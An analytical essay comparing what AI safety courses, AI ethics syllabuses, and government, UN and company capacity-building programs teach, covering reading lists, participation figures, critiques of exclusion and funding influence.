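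| Course | Catastrophic threats | Work | Discrimination | Unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, spring 2026 | Pandemics, infrastructure collapse, power concentration, gradual disempowerment | Core reading in one option | No title on the lists checked | Remark in an optional essay |
| BlueDot Impact, September 2026 | Loss of control, authoritarianism, biological misuse | No heading | No heading | No heading |
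| MAIA, summer 2026 | Power-seeking AI, bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, gradual disempowerment | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| Center for AI Safety textbook | Malicious use, AI race, organizational accidents, rogue AI | Discussed with automation | Section on fairness | Section on distribution |

*AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Windows on Theory, 2025) announced a fall 2025 Harvard course by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI. Harvard and MIT students had to submit a first homework assignment to apply. Jay Chooi, who helps run Harvard's AI safety student group, hoped the course would reveal "important threat models that I may have overlooked", according to a write-up of the first week by Chooi, Siwek and Wang. This is one sign that people already in the field take such courses to broaden their views.

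Barak's own views overlap heavily with the other syllabuses. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he imagines how AI could lead to very bad outcomes by 2030, including loss of control to misaligned AI, the concentration of power in a few hands, and catastrophic misuse through cyberattacks or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. But he wrote this about a year after announcing the course, and a teacher's list of fears is weaker evidence of what a course teaches than its reading list, because professors often assign work on subjects that worry them less.

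The courses agree closely on catastrophic threats, even though a nonprofit, a student group and a professor designed them separately. The designers may have reached the same conclusions from the same evidence, or they may be drawing on the same small literature. Ngo assigned Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" in 2021, and it was still an optional reading on gradual disempowerment in 2026. BlueDot Impact also reuses material between its courses. Its unit for technical participants, *Minimising harm*, assigns a reading on each of the four threats from the spring strategy course.

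### What participants read and what they already believed

A syllabus shows what a course assigned, but participants may skip the material, forget it or disagree with it. BlueDot has published unusually detailed figures on participation. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 74% of participants attended the last teaching session, up from about 44% a year earlier. Only 39% attended the last project session, and 36% had submitted a project. These are good figures for a free online course, but about a quarter of participants still missed the last teaching session, and the syllabus can't show which parts of the course reached them.

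Far fewer participants opened the optional readings. Few of these texts had more than 20 participants mark them as read, although some people may have read a text without marking it. If the 2026 course is similar, few people saw Altman's remark about unequal access or the essay about workers. Core readings got an average rating of 4.35 out of 5. But a rating only shows whether people liked a text or found it useful, and participants gave the occasional low score mostly because they found a text too easy or too hard.

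In one session, participants voted on six statements about AI safety. Some were reassuring, such as that good AIs will protect us from bad ones, and others were alarming, such as that AIs will compete with humans for resources. The instructions encouraged a gut response. Participants then spent ten minutes in pairs, looking for the beliefs behind their different votes. Jones found that participants in BlueDot's trial groups "agreed probably too much", so the team tested other statements and considered further changes.

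That agreement can't be credited to the readings, because nobody asked the participants to vote before the course. Some of them probably already agreed when they applied. BlueDot Impact still looks for people with a particular outlook. The current page for its *AGI Strategy* course addresses readers who doubt that AI developers have "a serious plan" for a good outcome, which would probably put off someone who thinks AGI is a distraction from present harms.

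### Whether students can defend what they conclude

When participants in a discussion group agree, they may all understand the arguments, or they may have picked up the field's conclusions without being able to defend them against a well-informed critic. For example, they may have learned the claim that almost any goal would lead a powerful AI to seek resources, but not what an AI would have to be like for the claim to apply. They might then not notice if that assumption about the AI turned out to be wrong.

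In 2021, someone who had taken the first round of Ngo's course wrote that they had once assumed any superintelligence must pursue a goal, simply because developers train AI on an objective. One of Ngo's essays in the readings had shown them that this didn't follow. They pointed out that the required readings for that week in the revised curriculum took such goals for granted. Ngo agreed and quickly swapped in part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that examined the question, but only after a participant who already knew the counterargument had noticed the gap. Another graduate, from a later round, also wished the course had included more arguments against the standard case for AI risk.

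BlueDot's co-founder replies that people can't criticize a field until they know its main ideas, so an introduction has to explain those ideas first. A course of only about 25 hours that gave equal time to every objection would leave beginners with little grasp of what the objections were about. This defence is fair for a beginners' course, but weaker for one that also asks people to plan a career around its conclusions.

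BlueDot Impact has also added more disagreement. In *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, a unit for its governance course, participants choose a way to slow AI down and test it against critical readings by Bostrom and Belrose. They must consider whether slowing AI this way would delay important benefits, obstruct safety work or concentrate power. BlueDot's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* assigns an essay by Michael Nielsen, who thinks the basic danger is the power that deep knowledge gives to whoever has it, rather than rogue AI. Participants then consider what this would mean for every proposal they have studied so far. If Nielsen is right, many of those proposals were aimed at the wrong problem.

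University courses can demand more of students. Princeton POLARIS Lab's *AI Safety & Alignment* is a graduate course with classroom debates. For a session on misuse, students fill in a form before the debate and choose readings from a list or suggest their own. Students who have to argue in front of classmates quickly find out which claims they can't support. The course also has a graded final paper, which would be hard to offer in a free course for thousands of volunteers.

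At MIT, students in MAIA's program practice arguing for and against a proposed remedy but only have to explain the threats. Under the objectives in *Interpretability & Evals*, they should give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to catch a deceptive AI, and the week ends with a researcher's argument that it will never do so reliably. The objectives for the week on threats include no such exercise. Students should explain instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and then say why these ideas are central to concerns about advanced AI.

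Most of the criticism in these courses comes from people who share the catastrophic-risk framing but disagree about timing, causes or strategy. An ethics researcher would instead ask why a disputed future catastrophe should take priority over harms that are already happening, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini would ask why only preventing catastrophe should count as safety.

BlueDot could take up these questions in its newest material. The September 2026 outline puts "Examining the objections" near the end of the fourth unit, just before participants write their own assessment of the situation. By then they have spent a unit on harms and most of another on strategy. The section's effect will depend partly on who wrote the readings, because a summary by someone who rejects the criticism usually comes with an answer to it, while participants who read the critics directly have to work out their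 own.

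## What AI ethics courses and fellowships teach

University courses on AI ethics, and on computing ethics more generally, teach much of what BlueDot's reading lists leave out. There are hundreds of these courses and no dominant provider, so researchers have studied them by collecting many syllabuses and counting what is in them.

### Bias, privacy and the occasional catastrophe

*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) analyzed 115 technology ethics syllabuses. Most of the courses had modules on law and policy, on privacy and surveillance, on philosophy, and on inequality, justice and human rights. Courses on a single topic were most often about AI. Because teachers volunteered their syllabuses, the study can't show how common such courses are.

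For *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026), Aljedaani and Parthasarathy collected 955 AI course syllabuses from top US universities and looked for any material on AI ethics. Only 83 courses (9%) had some, and most of those gave it one or two sessions. The common themes were algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

Courses outside computer science departments cover similar topics. Northern Virginia Community College's *PHI 295* (2025), a philosophy course, covers bias, privacy, accountability, transparency and the social impact of automation. The University of Helsinki runs a free online course, Ethics of AI, on non-maleficence (the duty not to do harm), accountability, transparency, human rights and fairness. Like BlueDot's courses, it reaches thousands of people. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) used essays from 3,582 participants, including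 only those who took the course in English and agreed to share their work.

It is hard to tell how much this content has changed, because nobody seems to have repeated a study on the same kind of sample. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of technical machine-learning courses had any ethics content. The later study found 9%, but it covered a wider range of AI courses, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. Courses may now cover government more. Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) argue in *The AI Policy Module* that students need to learn about AI policy as well as AI ethics, and they designed a teaching module for it. But most of the courses in the 2020 study already combined ethics with policy, so this may be an existing practice spreading to more courses.

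None of these lists includes loss of human control or any other catastrophe. Courses may still cover these topics, because the lists give only common themes and "social impact" could include almost anything. Researchers also tend to start with an idea of AI ethics that leaves catastrophe out. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) introduces its review of 3,395 syllabuses by naming bias, privacy, accountability and societal impact as the issues at stake, and a reviewer looking for those four might not record a class on human extinction.

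A computer science student could have first encountered the idea of catastrophic AI risk in an ethics course. Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, found that one of the works most often referenced in computer science courses on AI ethics was *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much smarter than people could end humanity. They don't report how many courses used the book or whether the teachers agreed with it. Students in communications or information science departments were more likely to read Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* or Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which are about harm to Black people and the poor.

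### How many students take an ethics course

A computer science student may never take such a class. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’*, looked up the degree requirements at 250 universities in 33 countries. They sampled from the top 200 in a world ranking of computer science departments and added the remaining major US research universities. They counted a course only if its main subject was the ethical, legal, policy or social implications of computing, which excluded general ethics courses and technical courses with only a few sessions on these topics.

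| Computing ethics course | US public | US private | Outside the US | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities in the sample | 106 | 39 | 105 | 250 |
| Required for the degree | 45% | 26% | 24% | 33% |
| One way to meet a requirement | 6% | 15% | 2% | 6% |
| Elective only | 14% | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| Not offered | 35% | 36% | 62% | 46% |

The best-known departments did worse, with 14 of the 26 US universities in the ranking's top 100 offering no course of this kind. Weichert and colleagues suggest that departments treat ethics as expendable when the timetable is full. They cite a European survey in which 73% of the universities without any ethics teaching blamed a lack of time, and the same share blamed a lack of available staff.

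*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) found ethics requirements to be more common. Its researchers surveyed computer science students in the United States and Canada, then checked the requirements at universities from which several students had replied. Of these universities, 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the others required ethics modules. Part of the difference between the two studies is geographical, since the rate for US universities in the 250-university study is 40%. Neither sample represents American colleges in general. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (2026) criticizes earlier work for concentrating on top-ranked, research-heavy or accredited programs, which leaves out many small colleges.

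Most North American computing students probably hear something about ethics, but often only for a few hours. An engineer who later takes a 25-hour BlueDot course could easily spend more time on the harms of AI there than in a whole degree, and would have learned few other views to weigh against the course's catastrophic-risk framing.

### The charge that computer scientists shut out other disciplines

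Raji and colleagues worried less about how much ethics was taught than about whose knowledge the teaching used. They worked from a list that Casey Fiesler had crowd-sourced, so their study isn't independent of Fiesler's own. The list had 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities, but they could read the full syllabus for only 84 of the courses. Computer science departments ran 83 of the 254 courses, information and library science 54, philosophy 31, and engineering and communications 21 each.

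"You Can't Sit With Us", a 2021 survey of AI ethics courses, describes their approach as "exclusionary pedagogy". It argues that computer science courses reduce ethics to what engineers can handle with their own methods. A few consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets instead of readings and discussion. Only one course in the survey taught methods from the humanities and social sciences to supplement computational ones, and none discussed the limits of its own discipline's approach. Departments also seldom worked together. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, had separate AI ethics courses in law, information, computer science and history.

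Raji and colleagues think this produces false confidence. An engineer who has taken a short ethics course may come to believe in what they call the "ethical unicorn", a technologist who can solve technical and social problems alone. In practice, executives, sales staff and others often make the decisions that lead to harm, sometimes without telling the engineers what a system is for. An engineer trained this way could measure whether the health ministry's chatbot gives equally accurate advice in both languages, but would be less likely to ask who reads the complaints or whether the ministry's contract obliges anybody to act on them.

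For the same reason, Raji and colleagues object to ethics teaching that concentrates on the individual engineer's conscience. Some current courses still begin there. *Computer Ethics*, a University of Washington course (Weichert, 2026), introduces the subject through the code students write and the decisions they make. This is a natural way to interest programmers, and the course goes on to survey the wider influence of that code. The objection would apply only if students left thinking that better decisions by programmers were enough.

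The argument about exclusion is stronger than its evidence supports. A syllabus may omit a discussion of the limits of computational methods that the teacher holds every year. Raji and colleagues report that only five of the 254 courses had cross-disciplinary teaching or were open to students from various majors, but they had no syllabus to check for two-thirds of the 254. They also repeat a claim that most ethics courses come from within computer science. By their own figures, computer science ran a third of the courses, while humanities, social science and professional departments ran about half.

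Courses in the humanities and social sciences, in turn, rarely assigned anything by computer scientists, and some taught that quantitative fixes are insufficient because they abstract too much away. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this but concentrate on computer science because its graduates have more power over the systems. They count Bostrom among computer science's own authors, saying that all the writers its courses favored had a background or an affiliation in the field. He is better known as a philosopher, so at least one of the books those courses favored came partly from outside the field.

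If the reading lists are as separate as they appear, neither group of students gets the practice in judging between rival authors that Kuhn associated with the humanities. Some newer courses may do better. Gichoya and Ho (2026) promise to draw on policy, medicine and the social sciences as well as computing in *CS 512*, their graduate computer science course at Emory University.

### Race, power and access

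Other critics say that ethics courses neglect the people most at risk. A syllabus study in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) examined how often ethics courses for US computer science undergraduates dealt with race. It concluded that the vast majority of the courses were "acritical and supportive of the status quo". The researcher blamed this partly on the fact that the teachers are often computer scientists who have picked up some ethics but have no training in the study of race.

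Two later works come to similar conclusions. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) finds that AI ethics programs pay too little attention to historical injustice and the power structures behind technology. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) finds that the syllabuses it examined mostly dealt with fairness, bias and privacy, and that only four institutions mentioned justice. A language model coded the syllabuses, so the count is rough.

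These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Fiesler and colleagues, who found modules on inequality, justice and human rights in most of the courses they studied. The samples differ, since the 2020 study used courses that teachers in many departments had chosen to share. Another possible explanation is that some modules with "justice" in their titles cover statistical definitions of fairness, which a critic of power structures wouldn't accept as the same subject. Grace Barkhuff, who studies computing education at Georgia Tech, has said that "the ethics curriculum is not well defined right now". In *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum* (2025), Barkhuff and colleagues call for a wider range of authors and topics.

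Exclusion from AI's benefits, the main concern of the development framing, isn't among the common themes either, though the studies would have trouble detecting courses that do cover it. Of the 250 universities whose requirements Weichert and colleagues checked, one was in Africa and one in South America.

### Oxford's fellowship for established figures

The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI hosts the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, whose fellows work on "the most pressing ethical challenges in AI". Most of the 15 fellows it lists had substantial careers before they came. They include Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The programme has little in common with MATS or LASR Labs, where newcomers do research under a mentor.

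Few of the fellows are machine-learning researchers. The program has admitted two artists, a professor who teaches trade unionists, a researcher from Save the Children and the chief strategy officer of an American alliance of domestic workers. Fellows work on their own projects, not all of which end in a paper. Kit Green is using digital and performance art to explore the ethics of AI in therapy and elder care. Angela Oduor Lungati, who runs the Kenyan technology organization Ushahidi, is building a shared store of community-generated data. Her project fits the development framing at least as well as the ethics framing. Recruiting specialists from many fields lets the program avoid much of what Raji and colleagues complained about, but it does not change how engineers are trained.

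The program's descriptions of its fellows and their projects use "ethics" and "ethical" throughout, but "safe" only once, in the name of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, the association's president and one of the program's senior fellows, is a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has warned for years that people could lose control of very capable machines. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and studies bias in AI systems, is also a fellow of the program.

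The list of fellows shows that an ethics institute will invite people who are concerned about catastrophe, but not that the two framings have influenced each other. Buolamwini belongs to the inaugural group and Russell to another, so they may not have been there together. Both had formed their views on AI long before Oxford invited them, so any pattern in what these fellows believe is almost entirely a selection effect. Joint work by, say, Russell and the domestic workers' strategist would be better evidence that the framings have combined.

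### Black in AI Safety and Ethics

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) runs a research fellowship. Silva, a fellow based in Brazil, used it to study how the fields of AI safety and AI ethics treat racism. In the resulting paper, *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute argue that AI safety can't be achieved while racism against Black people goes unaddressed. They also report that published safety research hardly ever mentions race.

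The paper's definitions of "AI ethics" and "AI safety" closely match the ethics and catastrophic-risk framings, but it does not accept the boundary between them as fair. It argues that racism against Black people, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, has been catastrophic, and that a field that classifies it as "bias" has already decided whose suffering counts as a disaster.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include discrimination in AI safety by dropping the field's focus on catastrophe, while Silva and Oduro could accept that only catastrophes count and still insist that racism belongs. Silva and Oduro don't treat AI ethics as a model either. They repeat the criticism that it inherited from Western philosophy a habit of treating ethical problems as speculative puzzles whose answers apply to everyone.

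BASE supported the research, which was done mainly during the fellowship, so the program's conception of safety seems to show in Silva's work. A fellowship focused only on alignment would probably have steered Silva towards another project or turned the proposal down. But Silva may have held these views before applying, and one paper isn't enough to tell whether BASE taught them or chose someone who already had them. The case still shows that a fellowship can affect a field without changing anyone's mind, by paying for work that a person already wanted to do.

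### Courses that teach both framings

The Center for AI Safety's textbook covers safety and ethics and society in separate parts, and approaches both from a concern with catastrophic risk. Some ethics courses come closer to joining the two subjects by using "safety" in its everyday sense. St. Olaf College's *Ethics in Computer Science* (2025) lists work, identity, privacy, safety and justice as parts of people's lives that AI systems affect. In this sense, safety is something a person has or lacks, like privacy, and a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug and an engineered pandemic both clearly threaten it.

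Students in an ethics class that assigns *Superintelligence* one week and a report on biased sentencing software the next might see no connection between the two kinds of harm unless the teacher asks them to compare them. They could discuss which problem should get limited funding, or whether the same audit would catch both. Reading lists rarely show whether teachers ask for this comparison.

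## What governments, UN bodies and companies teach as capacity building

Governments and UN bodies arrange AI training for poorer countries, which they call capacity building. Its main subject is exclusion from AI's benefits, which barely comes up in BlueDot's reading lists or in the ethics syllabuses. China has made this training part of its foreign policy and publishes a good deal about it, though more about the speeches than the lessons.

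### China's action plan

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building. The resolution notes with concern that AI divides between and within countries are widening, and calls for equal opportunities to design, develop and use AI. It isn't binding and doesn't cover military AI. In a speech that September, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, counted 143 co-sponsors. Khushboo Razdan of the *South China Morning Post* called the vote a diplomatic win for Beijing and reported that the United States co-sponsored the resolution.

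Wang used the speech to launch a plan for carrying out the resolution. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) has five goals: connecting countries to AI infrastructure, using AI in industry and farming, training people, improving data, and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. It starts from the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't. It also adopts much of the ethics framing, with promises to counter racism and algorithmic bias in data sets and to protect the digital rights of women and children. On safety, it proposes joint risk assessments and offers to share China's methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI.

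Wang also said China was making sure that AI is "always under human control". People who frame AI safety around catastrophic risk would welcome the phrase, but neither the speech nor the plan describes how a country might lose control of an AI system or how it would find out. How officials spend their time once they arrive is better evidence of what China teaches, because a document meant for 143 governments can easily mention everybody's concerns.

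### The workshops

China promised ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The foreign ministry runs the best-known series. Nearly 40 countries took part in its first workshop, in Shanghai in 2024, by Wang's count. The second was in Beijing in May 2025, and China Daily (2025) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, praised China's plan in a video speech. Officials and experts from 20 countries came to Shanghai that October, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). The fourth workshop took place at Peking University in September 2026.

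It's hard to tell whether China kept its promise. Ahmed Saleh of Egypt's foreign ministry, who attended in October 2025, counted three workshops by then and called that remarkably fast. He was probably counting only the foreign ministry's series, and other Chinese ministries run courses that could count towards the ten it promised. Saleh had also visited in May, so attendance totals may count some people twice. In October 2026, China released a progress report on the plan. People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) covers a spokesperson's comments on the report, about digital sovereignty and a stronger voice for developing countries, but doesn't give the number of people trained.

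Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping made a much larger promise of 5,000 places in training and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year. Two Chinese courses in April 2026 had 21 and nearly 40 participants, so China would need roughly 25 to 50 courses of that size each year. BlueDot already trains more than 1,000 people a year, but its courses are online and much cheaper to expand.

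The October 2025 workshop lasted six days and included visits to robotics centers, universities and medical institutions. If Kuhn was right that people learn more from worked examples than from definitions, the visits matter more than the speeches, and the examples they offered were working machines. Dmitry Barovik, a professor at Belarusian State University, was impressed that every big Chinese company could build a large language model from scratch. Visiting a hospital that had tried a chatbot and given it up might have taught the officials as much, but no such visit appears in the Shanghai account.

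Speakers in September 2026 were more explicit about danger. China's assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolize AI (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value*, 2026). He argued that a wider gap between rich and poor would bring more conflict and instability. On this view, exclusion is partly a security problem, but the threat comes from inequality rather than from hackers or dangerous models.

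### Two weeks in Shanghai

The closest thing to a published syllabus comes from a two-week course that China's Ministry of Science and Technology hosted in Shanghai in April 2026. The 21 participants came from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda. An account by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University (CGAIG, 2026) names 17 of the 18 lecturers and their topics.

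| Theme | Lecturers named | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development and security | 1 | How China's AI governance balances the two |
| Strategy and theory | 5 | AI and the real economy, China's governance model |
| Applications in industry | 8 | Steel production, health care, seismic exploration, smartphones |
| Standards | 1 | Current work on AI standards |
| AI safety and governance | 2 | AI in public administration, information management |

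Almost half of the lecturers talked about applications. The two listed under "AI safety and governance" covered subjects that most people in the other programs wouldn't recognize as safety. A Peking University professor discussed how AI is changing public administration, and a business director from Midu Technology discussed "information management", which could mean anything from keeping records to monitoring what people post online. Neither topic is obviously about models that give bad advice, discriminate or help someone build a weapon. CGAIG describes each lecture in only one line, though, so the lecturers may have raised these problems.

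The course relied heavily on Chinese companies, which employed five of its 17 lecturers. The companies included ByteDance, the phone maker OPPO and the model developer MiniMax, which sent an expert in commercial operations. Participants also visited Ant Group and an industrial supplier. The lecturer on standards came from the China Electronics Standardization Institute. CGAIG doesn't say whether the participants practiced with any particular model, but the examples they saw and the standards they heard about were mostly or entirely Chinese.

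Other Chinese courses are closer to the security framing. In April 2026, the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organization based in China, ran a program on AI and cybersecurity in Hong Kong for nearly 40 officials, technical staff and company representatives from 16 countries and regions, including Ethiopia, Cambodia and Uruguay. A June 2025 course in Shanghai focused on the principles and practice of AI governance. Experts from China's internet regulator developed it with GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body. China Daily (2025) lists officials from India, Singapore and the United Kingdom among the participants, so Chinese training also reaches some countries that are neither poor nor friendly to Beijing.

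### What the UN has set up

Two years after the resolution, the UN had a new forum and a network of training centers. The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva on July 5, 2026. Representatives of 19 countries and organizations signed its framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). The network is too new to have a teaching record. Mehdi Snene, an adviser to the UN's technology envoy, warned in CGAIG's *WAIC 2026 Insights丨Mehdi SNENE* (2026) that it couldn't fill every gap in governance alone.

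The network and China's own program are linked. The Fudan center that described the Shanghai course also helped develop the network, according to CGAIG's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). In the United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Capacity Building Workshop*, a UN speaker thanked China's government, Zhejiang Province and Zhejiang University for supporting a workshop on AI for Africa and the Asia-Pacific. When Chinese and UN courses agree that the main danger is a widening divide, their agreement partly reflects their shared sponsor.

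The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The General Assembly had created it through a separate resolution, according to the United Nations (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. Such figures are much easier to find for conferences than for training. The AI for Good summit, also in Geneva, offered training sessions through the AI Skills Coalition. The Digital Watch article *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* reports that over 11,000 people attended the previous year's summit and a companion event, but not how many took a class.

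The Dialogue's program shows how the UN divides up the subject. Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva* lists its four themes as opportunities, closing AI divides through capacity building, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and accountability. Under this arrangement, exclusion is a serious problem but not a safety problem. Wang's speech similarly listed ethics, safety and capacity building as separate parts of AI governance. A course in this tradition may therefore teach that safety is one topic among several and that a country without AI has more urgent things to do, rather than that exclusion is itself a safety problem. Someone who learned this could agree completely with BlueDot about what "AI safety" means and still think safety work should wait.

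### UNESCO, aid-funded labs and India

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also trains officials, but bases its training on an ethics document. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, covers fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. In 2022, UNESCO and several partners opened a free online course on AI and the rule of law for judges, prosecutors and others who work in the courts. It covers AI in the justice system, algorithmic bias and human rights. This course and the Shanghai course both count as "AI capacity building", but they have almost no topics in common.

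British and Canadian aid goes more to institutions in Africa than to trips abroad. When Britain announced its AI for Development program with Canada and other partners at the Bletchley summit, the aims included creating at least eight responsible-AI research labs at African universities, helping at least ten countries develop sound rules for AI, and making AI useful to people who speak African languages. The program combines the development and ethics framings, since it treats both a lack of AI and badly designed AI as dangers. A lab also has more freedom than a visiting official to decide what to study, although it still has to interest its funders. Independent groups in Africa and Asia also teach catastrophic risk, with different backers.

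Before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its government launched YUVA AI for All, a free introduction to AI with a target of ten million people. The course takes about four and a half hours, less than a fifth of the time a BlueDot course takes. Most of it teaches skills, explaining what AI is and how to use it in study and work, with some advice on responsible use. A course this short could make people more comfortable with AI, but it probably has little effect on which dangers of AI they take most seriously.

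### Two safety institutes with new names

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

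The institute's research calls changed less than its name. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems from acting against people's wishes. Researchers worried about loss of control could still apply to the institute under its new "security" name, while those studying discrimination had been told it was no longer a focus. In Britain, at least, the security framing came to include much of the catastrophic-risk framing and displaced the ethics framing.

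The American change went further. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and on foreign AI systems. *Wired* had already reported in March 2025 that a new research agreement for the institute's outside partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the expected skills, and included a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Researchers could keep doing much the same experiments under the new terms but had a reason to describe them differently, so the wording of later proposals is poor evidence of what the researchers believe.

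The center's first major study of foreign models, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than leading American ones. Chinese officials promote open models as a way to end dependence, while American officials warn that the same kind of models are a security risk. A health ministry that sent one employee to Shanghai and another to Washington could get opposite advice about which chatbot to buy, and both recommendations might be sound but incomplete.

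### Horizon and its funders

Some governments host specialists that outside organizations have chosen and trained. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, teaches people with technical backgrounds how policymaking works in Washington and then helps place them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, usually for a year or two. Its fellows work on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies.

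In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Bordelon described Horizon's fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network that was steering Washington towards fears of an AI catastrophe. Critics told him that this focus would distract from the harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that the rules the network favored, such as licenses for advanced models, would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

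Horizon replied that it doesn't promote particular policies and that its fellows work for the offices that host them. It also says its funders have no say in which fellows it selects or where it places them. This defence has some merit, because a congressional office can turn down a fellow and decides what the fellow works on. Washington has also hosted science fellows with outside funding for decades, because Congress has few technical staff of its own.

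But the reply mainly addresses a charge of giving orders, and a funder can have influence without giving any. If Horizon's applicants come mostly through networks where people already worry about catastrophe, even a neutral selection process will send many such people to Congress. Bordelon's evidence is also incomplete, since he showed who paid and where the fellows worked, but not that any office changed its position because of a fellow. Showing that would require the kind of comparison Haas recommended, with similar offices that had no fellow.

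### Companies as teachers

OpenAI brought its training program, OpenAI Academy, to India in June 2025 in partnership with the government's IndiaAI Mission, with the stated aim of widening access to AI skills and tools. OpenAI planned to help train a million teachers to use generative AI, hold hackathons for students and provide material for the government's learning platforms, including the one for civil servants. It also promised selected startups and fellows credits for its paid services.

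All of these aims address too little use of AI. A company has good reasons to teach people how to check an answer or protect private data, because customers who get hurt leave. It has less reason to teach a ministry how to decide that it doesn't need the product, or how to switch to a competitor. The credits help a startup with no money, but its first product will then probably run on OpenAI's models.

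The programs can be compared on the same points, though some entries are thin because the sponsors publish so little about their teaching.

| Program | Who pays or hosts | Who takes part | What they do | Main danger | Models or standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese foreign ministry workshops | Chinese government | Officials and experts, mostly from developing countries | Talks and visits | Monopoly and a wider AI divide | Chinese systems on show |
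| Shanghai course, April 2026 | Chinese science ministry | 21 people from 12 countries | Lectures, mostly on applications | Falling behind | Chinese companies' examples, AI standards |
| UNESCO's rule-of-law course | UNESCO and partners | Judges and other court staff | Online lessons | Bias and violations of rights | UNESCO's ethics recommendation |
| AI for Development | British and Canadian aid, other donors | African researchers and governments | Research and policy work | Exclusion and badly designed AI | Local languages and data |
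| YUVA AI for All | Indian government | Anyone | Short online introduction | Lack of skills | General AI tools |
| Alignment Project | British government and partners | Researchers | Funded research | AI that acts against people's wishes | None prescribed |
| Horizon | Philanthropic donors | Technical specialists | Policy training, then a placement | Depends on the host office | None prescribed |
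| OpenAI Academy in India | OpenAI, with the Indian government | Teachers, students, civil servants, startups | Practice with AI tools | Lack of skills | OpenAI's |

### Influence, sales and demand

The consultancy Sinolytics argues in *South-South cooperation* that Beijing uses capacity building to gain influence over AI governance and counter American efforts to contain China, while Chinese companies get access to fast-growing markets that are more open to them than Europe or the United States. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, describes China's earlier AI governance initiative as part of a long effort to win over developing countries. *From innovation to deployment*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, argues that the Chinese idea of AI as a global public good is in tension with the power the state gains by supplying it.

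The UN resolution gives these critics some support. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. When reporters asked about American sanctions, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the sanctions didn't foster an inclusive environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. So a resolution about helping poor countries also gave China an argument in its own trade dispute. The United States still co-sponsored the resolution, presumably because it thought the clause harmless or the rest of the text worthwhile.

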